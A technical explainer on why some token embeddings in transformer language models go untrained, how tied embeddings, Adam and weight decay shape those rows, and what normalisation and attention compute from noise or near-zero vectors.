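# Untrained token embeddings: what a transformer language model does with a vector that training never updated

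## How a language model turns a token into a vector

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a single byte, or a control mark such as the one that opens a document. For every token in its vocabulary, the model stores a vector called an embedding, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. All the model's computation on a text starts from these embeddings. Training adjusts the numbers until they carry useful information about how each token is used. Some tokens in the vocabulary never occur in the training text, so their embeddings don't acquire a meaning. The model still accepts them as input and produces fluent prose, which may have nothing to do with what the user typed.

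### From text to token IDs

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens before the model runs. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted to splitting words. The algorithm starts from single characters. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. To cut up new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the learned merges in order.

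Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with the words low, lowest, newer and wider. The words contain ten different letters, and an end-of-word mark, written "·", brings the total to eleven symbols. Four merges then add "r·" (from "r" and "·"), "lo" (from "l" and "o"), "low" (from "lo" and "w") and "er·" (from "e" and "r·"), which makes a vocabulary of fifteen entries. Numbering the entries from 0, with the letters first in order of appearance, then the end mark, then the merges, gives each one a token ID.

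The phrase "low tower" contains a word, "tower", that is not one of the four, but its letters all appear in them, so the tokenizer can still handle the phrase. It splits it into six tokens (low, ·, t, o, w, er·) with the IDs 13, 10, 5, 1, 2 and 14.

Most tokenizers today start from bytes instead of characters. UTF-8, the standard encoding for text on the web, writes each character as one to four bytes, so 256 starting entries can cover any input, as Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) explain in *UTF-8 Plumbing*. A standard vocabulary consists of the 256 bytes, some reserved special tokens and the product of every merge. According to *Pruned BPE* (2026), some of these products serve mainly as steps toward longer tokens.

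### From the ID to a vector, and back to scores

The model keeps its embeddings in a matrix with one row per token, and the token ID is the row number. For "low tower", the model copies rows 13, 10, 5, 1, 2 and 14. The model card for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, lists 4,096 numbers per row. The lookup doesn't use the token's spelling, so any connection between row 1 and the letter o comes from training.

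In the toy example, every o in the four words follows an l, so the merges always absorb it. A model trained only on those words would never look up row 1, the row for o, and training would never update it. The same is true of the rows for l, r, "lo" and "r·", so five of the fifteen entries go untrained. Tokenizing "low tower" does produce an o, and the model can still look up row 1 because the row exists and contains numbers.

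The copied row becomes the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each text position that every layer adds its output to. GPT-J has 28 layers, each with one attention block and one feed-forward block. A normalisation layer rescales the vector to a standard size before each block uses it. LayerNorm, one common version, subtracts the average of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by their root mean square. Both then multiply the results by learned scaling factors.

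The attention block carries information between positions. At each position, it compares the current vector with those at earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. In GPT-J, it expands the vector from 4,096 numbers to 16,384, applies a simple nonlinear function, and reduces the result to 4,096 numbers.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector h with each of a second set of vectors, the output rows, which has one row per token. If u is a token's output row, u·h is that token's logit, its raw score as the next token. The model turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results over the vocabulary. After "low", the toy model would compute fifteen logits and fifteen probabilities. Training runs this computation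 on real text, then shifts the model's numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Each number's gradient determines the direction and size of its shift.

### Tied and untied embeddings

A model uses an embedding row to represent each token in the input and an output row to score it as a possible output. These rows are in two separate matrices when the embeddings are untied. Tied embeddings use one matrix for both purposes, so each token has a single row.

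Tying saves proportionally more memory in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues calculate in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) that the two matrices make up over 73% of the parameters in Pythia 70M, a very small research model, but only about 9% at 2.8 billion parameters. Small models therefore tend to tie their embeddings, while large ones mostly do not. In the Qwen3 family, models of up to 4 billion parameters tie them and those of 8 billion or more do not. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as tied and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 as untied.

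If a token never appears in the training text, whether training updates its embedding depends on whether the model is tied, meaning that it uses the same matrix for input embeddings and output logits. In an untied model, an input embedding row receives a gradient only when its token occurs in the input. The absent token's row therefore keeps its starting value, unless weight decay (a rule that shrinks weights slightly at each step) reduces it. In a tied model, the same row is also used to compute the token's logit. The model computes a logit for every token at every position, so the row changes throughout training even though the token never occurs in the input.

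The output side also seems to influence the shared row more than the input side does in general. Lopardo and colleagues fitted a linear map between the matrices of two OLMo-1B releases, one tied and one untied, and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The tied rows had an average similarity of 0.719 to the untied output rows and 0.525 to the untied embedding rows. The two releases were trained on different versions of the data, so the comparison is imperfect, but GPT-Neo and Pythia, which were trained on the same data, gave the same ordering (0.637 against 0.507).

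### Random starting values

Before training starts, developers fill every row with small random numbers, called the initialisation noise, often with a standard deviation of 0.02. EasyDeL, a third-party software library, uses that value by default in its GPT-J configuration, which is evidence of the convention but not of how GPT-J itself was initialised. A row of 4,096 such numbers has a length of about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28. Two such rows are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity typically within a few hundredths of zero.

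Embedding rows in regular use leave this region slowly. In the untied OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found that after 10,000 training steps and about 20 billion tokens, most embedding rows still had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0, close to where they started. After 20,000 steps, the average embedding row still had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with its starting value, compared with 0.56 for the output rows. Early in such a run, length alone would hardly distinguish rows that training has updated from rows it has not.

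### How tokens come to be missing from the training text

Developers fix the tokenizer before they train the model, and often build it from different text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives the usual explanation for untrained embeddings, which is that a string appeared often enough in the tokenizer's text to get a vocabulary entry, but too rarely in the model's text to acquire a meaningful embedding. GPT-J's developers, for example, reused the tokenizer from GPT-2, an earlier model by OpenAI. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched the vocabularies of many open models for poorly trained tokens. They confirmed that " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token) was poorly trained in GPT-J, but did not confirm this in GPT-2. They found very few such tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B, which was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer, the Pile.

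Matching the two texts does not remove the fragments that merges leave behind, like "lo" in the toy case. Sennrich and colleagues noted in a footnote that every "safeguar" in their training text had merged into "safeguard". Similarly, GPT-2's tokenizer contains " TheNitrome", a leftover of " TheNitromeFan". In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) classed roughly 4 to 10% of the plain-ASCII tokens in six widely used tokenizers as such leftovers, including " includ" and " delet" in Qwen's. Most of these still occur, but rarely. For example, the typo "asssembly" splits into "ass" and "sembly", a fragment that correctly spelled text almost never produces.

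Thirteen of the 256 byte values (C0, C1 and F5 to FF in hexadecimal) cannot occur in valid UTF-8, as the table of legal byte sequences that Firestone and colleagues reproduce implies. C0, for instance, could only begin a two-byte encoding of a character that already has a one-byte encoding, which UTF-8 does not allow. Land and Bartolo found such bytes to be a common source of untrained tokens, though some vocabularies leave them out and list only the 243 usable values. *TokEval* (2026) describes three tokenizers that also lack usable bytes, because their training program created entries only for bytes in its English sample. Any other byte has no token and no embedding row.

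Developers deliberately keep reserved special tokens out of the text so that someone can later give them a function without changing the tokenizer. Jamba v0.1, a model from AI21, has 1,542 untrained special tokens by Land and Bartolo's count, and the marker that opens a text is the only special token with signs of training. However, tokens that should be untrained, such as the mask marker, often turn out to have been trained, probably because they appear as ordinary text in code and guides about language models. *MUTANT* (2025) added dummy tokens with zero occurrences as a reference point for finding others like them.

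Some rows of the matrix belong to no token. GPT-J's tokenizer has 50,257 tokens, but its matrix has 50,400 rows because a rounder size runs more efficiently on the chips that trained it. No text produces the 143 extra IDs, so the model looks up those rows only if a programmer enters the IDs directly.

Finally, developers add tokens to an existing vocabulary. According to *Task-Centric Acceleration of Small-Language Models* (2026), the widely used Hugging Face software keeps added tokens outside the merge table, and the tokenizer looks for them before it applies any merges. Each added token needs a new row, which stays untrained until further training uses it. Rakuten 7B was made by extending an existing model's vocabulary for Japanese and then continuing training, but a few of the new tokens remained under-trained, including 稲田大学, a fragment of the name of Waseda University (早稲田大学). In the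 Command R models from the company Cohere, Land and Bartolo found over 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that the tokenizer never produces, even when the emoji appears in the text. Their rows appear untrained.

### Untrained, under-trained and glitch tokens

An under-trained token occurred too rarely in the training text for its row to carry a reliable meaning. An untrained token is the extreme case, one that never occurred at all. Developers seldom publish token counts, so for most models researchers have to infer a token's history from the rows themselves. Land and Bartolo call a token "untrained" only when there are clear signs that it never occurred. Their evidence indicates that " SolidGoldMagikarp" is under-trained in GPT-J, but whether it is untrained remains open.

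A glitch token is one on which the model misbehaves, whatever the token's training history. Land and Bartolo use the term more loosely, for tokens nearly or entirely absent from training. The number of glitch tokens depends on the test. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and classified it as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. By this rule, 22,026 of Llama-3.1-8B's 128,256 tokens (17%) were glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo used a stricter test, in which the model had to give the token less than 1% probability across prompts that repeat it many times. Typically, 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary met this criterion.

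The glitch tokens that make up a sixth of Llama's vocabulary did not necessarily all lack training. Depending on the model, 15 to 29% of the glitch tokens Tang and colleagues found failed only the character count, and a model can miscount the letters of a word it otherwise uses correctly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 has the same vocabulary as the smaller model but had 15,878 glitch tokens, about 6,000 fewer. If the two models trained on much the same text, token frequency cannot account for the difference. A study of glitch tokens therefore supports conclusions about untrained rows only if it also establishes the tokens' training history.

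A model may almost never output a token even though training has updated the token's vector. The embedding row for Jamba's opening marker shows clear signs of training, yet the highest probability the model gave the marker in Land and Bartolo's prompts was about one in a hundred million. Land and Bartolo describe such tokens, which occur only as input, as a general weakness of tests that rely on prompting.

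Poorly trained tokens can also pass the prompt test. Land and Bartolo ranked the tokens of OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data is public, by how under-trained their rows looked. The ranking closely tracked how often each token appeared in the training data. Of the 993 most suspect tokens, 175 failed the test and 818 passed. Some of the 818 may have had enough training, since the group is only the bottom 2% of the ranking, and a prompt full of repetitions makes copying easy. When Land and Bartolo extended the test to 49,575 tokens, the number of failures rose only to 191. GPT-J's 143 surplus rows are as untrained as a row can be, but users will never see one misbehave because no typed text leads to them.

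## What training does to an embedding row that is never looked up

In some models, an untrained token's embedding row keeps the random values it had before training. In others, the row shrinks to a few trillionths of its original length, or training changes it through the output scores. Which of these happens depends on whether the model ties its input and output embeddings, whether its developers apply weight decay to them, and how many steps training takes.

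### The input side

Each training step uses a batch of text, and the loss measures how poorly the model predicted it. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the training program averages these losses over the batch.

Let e_k be the embedding row of token k in an untied model. If token k doesn't occur in the batch, the model never looks up e_k, so the loss doesn't depend on it, and the gradient of the loss with respect to e_k is exactly zero.

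Let δ_t be the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that enters the residual stream at position t. Since that vector is a copy of an embedding row, the chain rule gives the gradient for row k as the sum of δ_t over the positions where token k occurs. The sum has one term for each occurrence of the token in the batch, so the gradient is zero if the token never occurs.

Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a small number called the learning rate, η, so a zero gradient leaves the row where it was. Most language models instead train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which also take past gradients into account. For every number in the model, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

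m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

change = −η · m / (√v + ε)

If the gradient g is zero at every step, m and v stay at zero, and Adam changes the row by −η · 0/(0 + ε) = 0, where the constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division of zero by zero. An unused row therefore stays exactly at its starting value.

A single occurrence of the token moves the row only slightly. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, one isolated gradient late in training immediately moves each number in the row by about 0.45η, where η is the learning rate. The average m then fades over the following steps but keeps moving the row, for a total of about 5.8η. This total hardly depends on how large the gradient was, because Adam divides by the gradient's typical size. At a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the total is about 0.0009, compared with a typical starting value of 0.02. Without weight decay, the row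 of a token that occurred once would therefore differ from its starting noise by only about 4% of its length.

### The output side

Every output row, by contrast, receives a gradient at every position. Write z_k = u_k·h for the logit of token k, where u_k is its output row and h the final hidden vector. If y is the actual next token, the loss at that position is

ℓ = log(Σ_j exp(z_j)) − z_y,

which is the starting point of *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026). The derivative of the first term with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. This is p_k, the probability that the model gives to token k. The second term contributes −1 if k is the correct token and nothing otherwise. Since z_k = u_k·h, the gradient for the row is (p_k − 1)h for the correct token and p_k·h for every other token.

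Suppose an untrained model gives each of the toy vocabulary's fifteen entries a probability of 1/15, and the token after "low" is the end mark. Gradient descent adds 14/15 of ηh to the end mark's output row and subtracts 1/15 of ηh from each of the other fourteen rows, including the row for o. Because o is never the correct answer in that training text, its row only moves away from the hidden vectors.

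Each such step lowers the token's logit for the same h by η·p_k·|h|², where |h| is the length of h. The steps add up along any direction that the hidden vectors have in common and partly cancel in the others. The gradients for tokens that are never correct all use the same hidden vectors and differ only through p_k, so the embeddings of these tokens move in much the same direction. Of two such tokens, the one with the higher logit also has the higher p_k, so its embedding takes the larger step, which reduces the difference between the two embeddings along h.

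Land and Bartolo credit this observation to *Too Much in Common* (Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, 2021). As a working hypothesis, Land and Bartolo suggest that the model learns a constant vector that the residual stream shares with these output rows, which lets it give very negative logits to tokens that are never correct. The derivation explains why the rows should move together, but it does not show that a trained model contains such a vector.

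The gradient p_k·h is small because p_k starts at about 0.00002 in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and then falls. Adam largely cancels this out by dividing by the gradient's typical size. If the gradient for an entry of the row keeps the same sign, Adam moves that entry by close to the learning rate η per step. At η = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, about 130 such steps would move an entry by 0.02, its typical starting size. The shared movement can therefore match the starting noise very early in training.

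The constant ε limits how long this lasts, because Adam's steps shrink once the gradient is smaller than ε. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the second generation of the open OLMo models, describes lowering ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ to make early training faster and more stable. With the older value, a starting gradient of 0.00002 is only twice ε, so output rows for absent tokens would move more slowly and lose speed sooner.

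The gradients of all the output rows add up to zero at each position because the probabilities add up to one, so the average output row does not move under plain gradient descent. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) points out that the updates no longer add up to zero under standard Adam, which divides each row's gradient by that row's own typical gradient size. The whole set of rows can then drift together.

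In an untied model, a drift shared by every output row doesn't change the predicted probabilities, because it shifts all the logits by the same amount. Only the movement of the absent tokens' rows relative to the other rows matters. In a tied model, the same drift also changes every vector the model reads as input. Land and Bartolo found that the rows of the tied Gemma models were very similar to each other, and they cite others who have attributed such similarity to a shared drift.

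### How tying moves the input vector

With tied embeddings, the input embedding e_k and the output embedding u_k are the same row, and its gradient is the sum of an input part and an output part. For an absent token the input part is zero, so only the output part, p_k·h, moves the row, which lowers the token's probability as an output. If a user later types the token, the model uses this same row as its input embedding.

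With untied embeddings, a token's input and output rows can end up with very different lengths. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 979 tokens whose input rows had shrunk to less than a millionth in length. For 901 of them (92%), the output row was at least 0.3 times as long as the median output row in the same model.

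### How weight decay shrinks an unused row

AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient. At step t, it multiplies a weight by (1 − η_t·λ), where η_t is the current learning rate and λ is the decay setting, often 0.1. An input row with no gradient undergoes no other change, so after T steps its length is

|e_k(T)| = |e_k(0)| × (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ)…(1 − η_Tλ),

which is very close to |e_k(0)| × exp(−λ × the sum of the learning rates).

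With an average learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.0015% of the row. Over a million steps, this multiplies the row's length by about e⁻¹⁵, or 3 × 10⁻⁷. A row of 4,096 numbers that started with a length of 1.28 would end at about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Over 100,000 steps, the exponent is only −1.5, so the same row would keep 22% of its length and end at about 0.29.

How much the row shrinks depends on the number of steps, not the amount of text. Training on the same text with batches twice as large, at the same learning rate, takes half as many steps. In the long example, this changes the exponent from −15 to −7.5, and the row ends up more than a thousand times longer than with the smaller batches.

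Weight decay multiplies every number in the row by the same factor, so the row's direction stays the same. Two unused rows that started nearly at right angles stay nearly at right angles, however short they become.

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with public training data. They found 251 input rows shorter than 10⁻⁶, and none of the corresponding tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. Every token that did occur had a row between 0.11 and 0.60 in length.

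The sample is only about 0.007% of the 5.13 trillion tokens in the full run, so a token's absence from it is weak evidence that the token never occurred. The row lengths are stronger evidence. Of the 251 rows, 250 had lengths between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹². These lengths imply an exponent of about −26.3, which is within the range of −26 to −27 expected from the published learning-rate schedule. Their relative spread was 1.59%, close to the 1.56% expected of random rows of that width. These rows therefore look like their initial random values scaled down to nearly zero.

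The remaining row had a length of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, almost 200,000 times that of the others. Its token may have occurred partway through training, which would have lengthened the row again before decay resumed.

Some models have much shorter rows. Liu and colleagues measured rows with a length of 6.6 × 10⁻³⁶ in Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. They calculate that a peak learning rate of 1.2 × 10⁻³, three times that of OLMoE, can shrink rows to about 10⁻³⁵ over a million steps.

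Fine-tuning adds little to the shrinkage because it uses fewer steps and lower learning rates. Liu and colleagues adapted Nemotron to Telugu in 1,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and weight decay in that run could shorten an unused row by at most 0.2%. Fine-tuned models keep the near-zero rows of the model they start from.

### Weight decay with tied embeddings

In a tied model, weight decay and the output gradient act on the same row. The final row is the starting noise, multiplied by the same shrinking factor as before, plus all the updates from the output gradient, with older updates shrunk more than recent ones. After a million steps at the rates above, practically none of the starting noise remains. The row consists almost entirely of updates that absent tokens share, so their rows should be close to each other. Researchers have measured this collapse in small transformers.

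Weight decay does not necessarily shrink the whole row to zero. If the row points away from the hidden vectors, shortening it moves the token's negative logit closer to zero and raises the token's probability p_k. The gradient p_k·h then grows and pushes the row away from the hidden vectors again.

Without weight decay, a tied row ends up as its starting noise plus the shared movement. Two absent tokens then differ by about as much as they did at the start, except that the output gradient narrows the difference.

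Liu and colleagues trained four small models to compare tied and untied embeddings, with and without weight decay on them. Each model had four layers, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 500 tokens that never occurred in training. The layers were Mamba layers, which carry information between positions without attention. The derivation of the zero input gradient does not depend on the layer type, so the result for untied rows should also hold for transformers.

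Training lasted 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻³ and a weight decay of 0.1. In the untied model with decay, all 500 unused input rows shrank by a factor that matched the prediction to five significant digits. With tied embeddings, or with decay turned off for the embeddings, the rows stayed at a normal length.

The run was too short to produce near-zero rows. The formula gives an exponent of −0.9, so even the untied rows with weight decay kept about 41% of their length. The experiment confirms the rule for shrinkage, but the evidence for near-zero rows comes from released models. Liu and colleagues report the tied rows' lengths but not their directions, so the experiment does not show how much of the starting noise survived in them.

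A survey of 291 open model repositories supports the distinction between tied and untied models. The survey counted only near-zero rows (cutoff 10⁻⁶) whose tokens can result from ordinary text. None of the 101 tied models had such a row, compared with 67 of the 190 untied models (35%).

An untied model without one may still apply decay to its embeddings. Its unused tokens may all be unreachable from text, or its training may have been too short for them to fall below the cutoff. The example with an average rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ falls below the cutoff only near the end of its million steps.

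### Different decay rules in OLMo, GPT-NeoX and Pythia

Developers disagree about which parameters to apply weight decay to and, according to Land and Bartolo, often document their choice poorly. Land and Bartolo learned of several rules directly from the models' developers.

The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, and the embedding rows of its unused tokens were not near zero. Its successor, OLMo v1.7, applied weight decay to the embeddings, and the rows of its unused tokens had lengths near zero. Both results follow from the derivation for untied embeddings.

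GPT-NeoX and Pythia, two related sets of models from the research group EleutherAI, use weight decay, but only on weights that take part in the forward pass, the computation that produces the predictions. Neither the gradient nor the decay therefore changes an absent token's input row, and a rare token's row decays only on the steps in which the token occurs. Land and Bartolo found that the lengths of unused rows in these models were low but not near zero, and were still a good guide to which tokens lacked training.

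The survey by Liu and colleagues fits this account. They found no reachable near-zero rows in GPT-NeoX 20B or in the Pythia models they checked, although Land and Bartolo had confirmed a few under-trained tokens in both families, such as "FFIRMED".

### Why OLMo stopped decaying its embeddings

After OLMo v1.7, the OLMo developers changed their rule again. They based the change on evidence about how the whole model trained, and the effect on untrained tokens was incidental.

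*OLMoE* (2024) describes excluding embeddings from weight decay as common practice, but reports that decaying them gave slightly better performance. For simplicity, the developers applied decay to every parameter in OLMoE-1B-7B, which produced the 251 near-zero rows that Liu and colleagues later found.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, published a few months later, reports the opposite decision, made because of instability during training. Decay had made all the embeddings too short, including those of tokens in regular use. After normalisation, a small change to a short vector has a larger effect than the same change to a long one, so short embeddings cause large gradients in the first layers. In the experiment, embedding lengths gradually fell and gradients rose when decay was on.

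The developers also counted spikes, defined as values at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000. With decay on the embeddings, 0.16% of values were spikes, compared with 0.092% in a similar run without it. The developers described the effect on stability as modest. They tried other remedies for short embeddings, but these affected how fast the model learned, so they turned off decay for the embeddings. The embedding lengths then settled at a level the developers considered healthy.

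The next generation kept this choice, and the configuration table in *Olmo 3* (2025) lists "No" for weight decay on embeddings. The 7-billion-parameter models in both generations have untied embeddings, so the input row of a token absent from the training data should keep its starting value. Liu and colleagues found no reachable near-zero rows in any OLMo 2 or Olmo 3 model they surveyed. They recommend turning off weight decay for input embeddings in new models.

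Land and Bartolo suggested in 2024 that the decay rule might affect how well a model learns rare tokens and how severely under-trained tokens disrupt it, but they knew of no systematic comparison in recent language models. The OLMoE and OLMo 2 experiments compare performance and stability, and Liu and colleagues compared the lengths of unseen rows in four small models. These results do not settle whether a model handles an untrained token better when its row is full-length noise or almost zero.

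The table gives the expected state of an absent token's input row under each combination. The entries for tied embeddings follow from the derivation, and the row lengths that Liu and colleagues measured support them.

| Embeddings | Weight decay on embeddings | The row after training | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | None | Starting noise, unchanged | OLMo v1, OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B |
| Untied | Only on rows the model looks up | Starting noise, unchanged | GPT-NeoX 20B, Pythia |
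| Untied | On all rows, short training | Starting noise in the same direction, but shorter | 22% of the length after 100,000 steps in the worked example |
| Untied | On all rows, long training | Starting noise in the same direction, with a length near zero | OLMo v1.7 7B, OLMoE-1B-7B |
| Tied | None | Starting noise plus a movement shared with other absent tokens | A small test model of Liu and colleagues |
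| Tied | On all rows, short training | Partly shrunken starting noise plus the shared movement | A small test model of Liu and colleagues |
| Tied | On all rows, long training | Almost entirely the shared movement, at a normal length | The expected result after a million steps at the rates in the worked example |

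## What the network computes from an untrained vector

In an untied model, the embedding row of a token absent from the training data ends training either as random noise at its original length or shrunken, sometimes almost to zero. When a user types the token, the model copies that row into the residual stream and runs its usual calculation. Working through the formulas with one row of each kind shows which parts of the calculation the token affects. Researchers have measured some of these steps, but mostly on random vectors that belong to no token.

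### Why an untrained row causes no error

The embedding matrix does not store how often training used each row, so the lookup returns an untrained row the same way it returns a trained one.

Every later step is arithmetic that gives a result for any vector of real numbers. The model multiplies by stored weights, adds, applies simple functions and divides only by positive numbers. Softmax, for example, which turns scores into probabilities or attention weights, divides by a sum of exponentials, which is always positive. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) point out in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* that analyses usually assume a transformer acts on the whole vector space, while in a language model it acts only on the vectors in the embedding matrix. Training shapes the model's response to an even smaller set, the vectors of tokens that occur in the training text, so its response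 to any other vector is whatever the same arithmetic happens to produce.

A token ID with no row in the embedding matrix normally stops the program with an index error. GPT-J's matrix has 50,400 rows, numbered from 0, so ID 50,400 has no row. The error can occur when a developer adds a token to the tokenizer but forgets to enlarge the matrix.

An untrained row contains only ordinary finite numbers, so it doesn't cause the errors that an infinite value would. If a row contained an infinite value, the normalisation layer would divide infinity by infinity and produce NaN ("not a number"). Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so it would spread through the position's vector, then through attention to later positions, and finally to the logits. A program that tries to sample the next token from those logits typically stops with an error.

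Even a row of exact zeros does not cause division by zero, because normalisation layers add a small constant ε before they divide. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) states that this is the constant's purpose. The shortest rows found in Nemotron have lengths near 10⁻³⁵, and the squares of their entries are too small for a 32-bit number. The computer rounds these squares to zero, so the layer divides by √ε.

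### Two rows through the first normalisation layer

*Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) writes RMSNorm as

RMSNorm(x) = x / √(|x|²/d + ε),

where d is the number of entries in the vector and |x|²/d is their mean square. The learned scaling factors that follow are set aside here. With d = 4,096, an ordinary vector leaves the layer with entries of typical size 1 and a length of √4,096 = 64.

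A noise row with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a mean square of 4 × 10⁻⁴. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a common value, the layer divides the row by √(4.1 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.0202. This increases the row's length from 1.28 to 63.2, which is 0.988 of the full size.

A decayed row with entries near 10⁻⁶ has a mean square of 10⁻¹², which is negligible next to ε, so the layer divides the row by √10⁻⁵ = 0.00316. This increases its length from 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.02, which is still about 3,000 times shorter than the layer's usual output.

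*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) introduced RMSNorm as a step whose output does not depend on the scale of its input. When ε is added to the mean square, this holds only if the mean square is much larger than ε. The divisor is always at least √ε, so with ε = 10⁻⁵ the layer can enlarge a vector by a factor of at most about 316.

The table gives the output's size as a fraction of full size for several embedding rows and values of ε. The second row is the example from the previous section that kept 22% of its length after 100,000 steps, and the last has entries as small as those in OLMoE-1B-7B's near-zero rows.

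| Row | Typical entry | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at its starting length | 0.02 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Noise after 100,000 steps of decay | 0.0045 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.000 |
| Near-zero row | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.71 |
| Row as short as OLMoE's | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Moderate decay therefore makes little difference to the first layer. For the near-zero row, the layer's input is either almost zero or 71% of full size, depending on ε.

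*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of ε on whole models. The 1.5-billion-parameter models were trained from unusually small starting weights, with a calculated mean square of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, far below an ε of 10⁻⁵. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹² reduced their loss by about 0.038. With standard starting weights, the same change reduced the loss by only about 0.001. The experiment confirms that ε can hide differences in scale in a working model, though it did not test untrained tokens.

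LayerNorm treats the noise row in much the same way, because the average it subtracts is only about 0.0003. It usually also adds a learned bias vector, as in GPT-2 and GPT-J, and its output for any near-zero row is then roughly that vector. Before the first layer, GPT-2 also adds a learned position vector to the token's row, so its residual stream would not start near zero even if the row were near zero.

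### What a noise row does in the first attention block

An attention block consists of several heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies the normalised vector x̂ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

q = W_Q x̂,  k = W_K x̂,  v = W_V x̂.

The attention score from position i to position j is q_i·k_j / √d_h, where d_h is the number of entries in a query. Softmax turns the scores for the current position and all earlier ones into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

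Each entry of the query is the dot product of x̂ with one row w of W_Q. Training has adjusted these rows to pick up features of the tokens that occurred in the text. A random vector is nearly at right angles to any such row. If we choose coordinates so that w lies along the first axis, the cosine between w and a random unit vector is the vector's first entry. The squares of the vector's 4,096 entries add up to 1, and the entries all have the same distribution, so the average square is 1/4,096 and the typical size of the cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016.

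A trained token whose vector has length 64 and a cosine of 0.2 with w produces a query entry of 0.2 × 64 = 12.8 times the length of w. The untrained token's random vector typically produces an entry about as large as the length of w, with a random sign. It matches every learned feature only weakly. These weak matches still add up to a query, key and value of substantial length, but their directions are arbitrary.

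The tokens nearest to the vector don't give it a meaning either. Among 50,257 unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the closest match to a random vector would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07. *Sam Marks's Shortform* lists the ten tokens closest to each of three random vectors in GPT-2-large. One list includes "Shelter", "wired" and "Maul", which have little in common, while another consists mostly of verbs such as "determines" and "consists".

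Because the untrained token's query is arbitrary, its position attends to earlier positions more or less by chance. Later positions attend to it by chance because its key is arbitrary too, and its value adds a random mixture to their attention output.

### What a near-zero row does there

In a model without bias terms, the near-zero row's query, key and value are about 3,000 times smaller than normal. An attention score that would otherwise be 5 becomes 0.0016, and e^0.0016 is 1.0016, so the attention weights are nearly equal. If the token is sixth in the text, each of the six positions gets about one sixth of its attention. Each head's output is then close to the average of the values at those positions, and the token's own value adds almost nothing to it.

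Later positions give the token an attention score of almost 0, whatever their queries are. Since e⁰ = 1, the token gets a weight of about 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the exponentials of the other positions' scores. Its value vector is also almost zero, so it adds almost nothing to the head's output but reduces the weight on the other positions. If one other position has a score of 3 and the rest have negligible exponentials, the token takes about 5% of the weight and the head's output shrinks by about 5%.

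Some researchers build this effect into attention deliberately. With ordinary softmax, a head's weights over the text must sum to 1 even when nothing there is relevant. In 2023, Miller proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than 1. *ReLIC* (2024) observes that this is the same as adding a token with a zero key and a zero value. In the first layer, a token with a near-zero embedding row acts as such a token for all the text after it.

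Trained models often create something similar called attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention but contribute little. Their value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that sink keys are small but structured, and that setting their largest dimension to zero greatly reduced the attention the sinks received. A near-zero row has no learned key of this kind, so it attracts much attention only when the other positions have negative scores.

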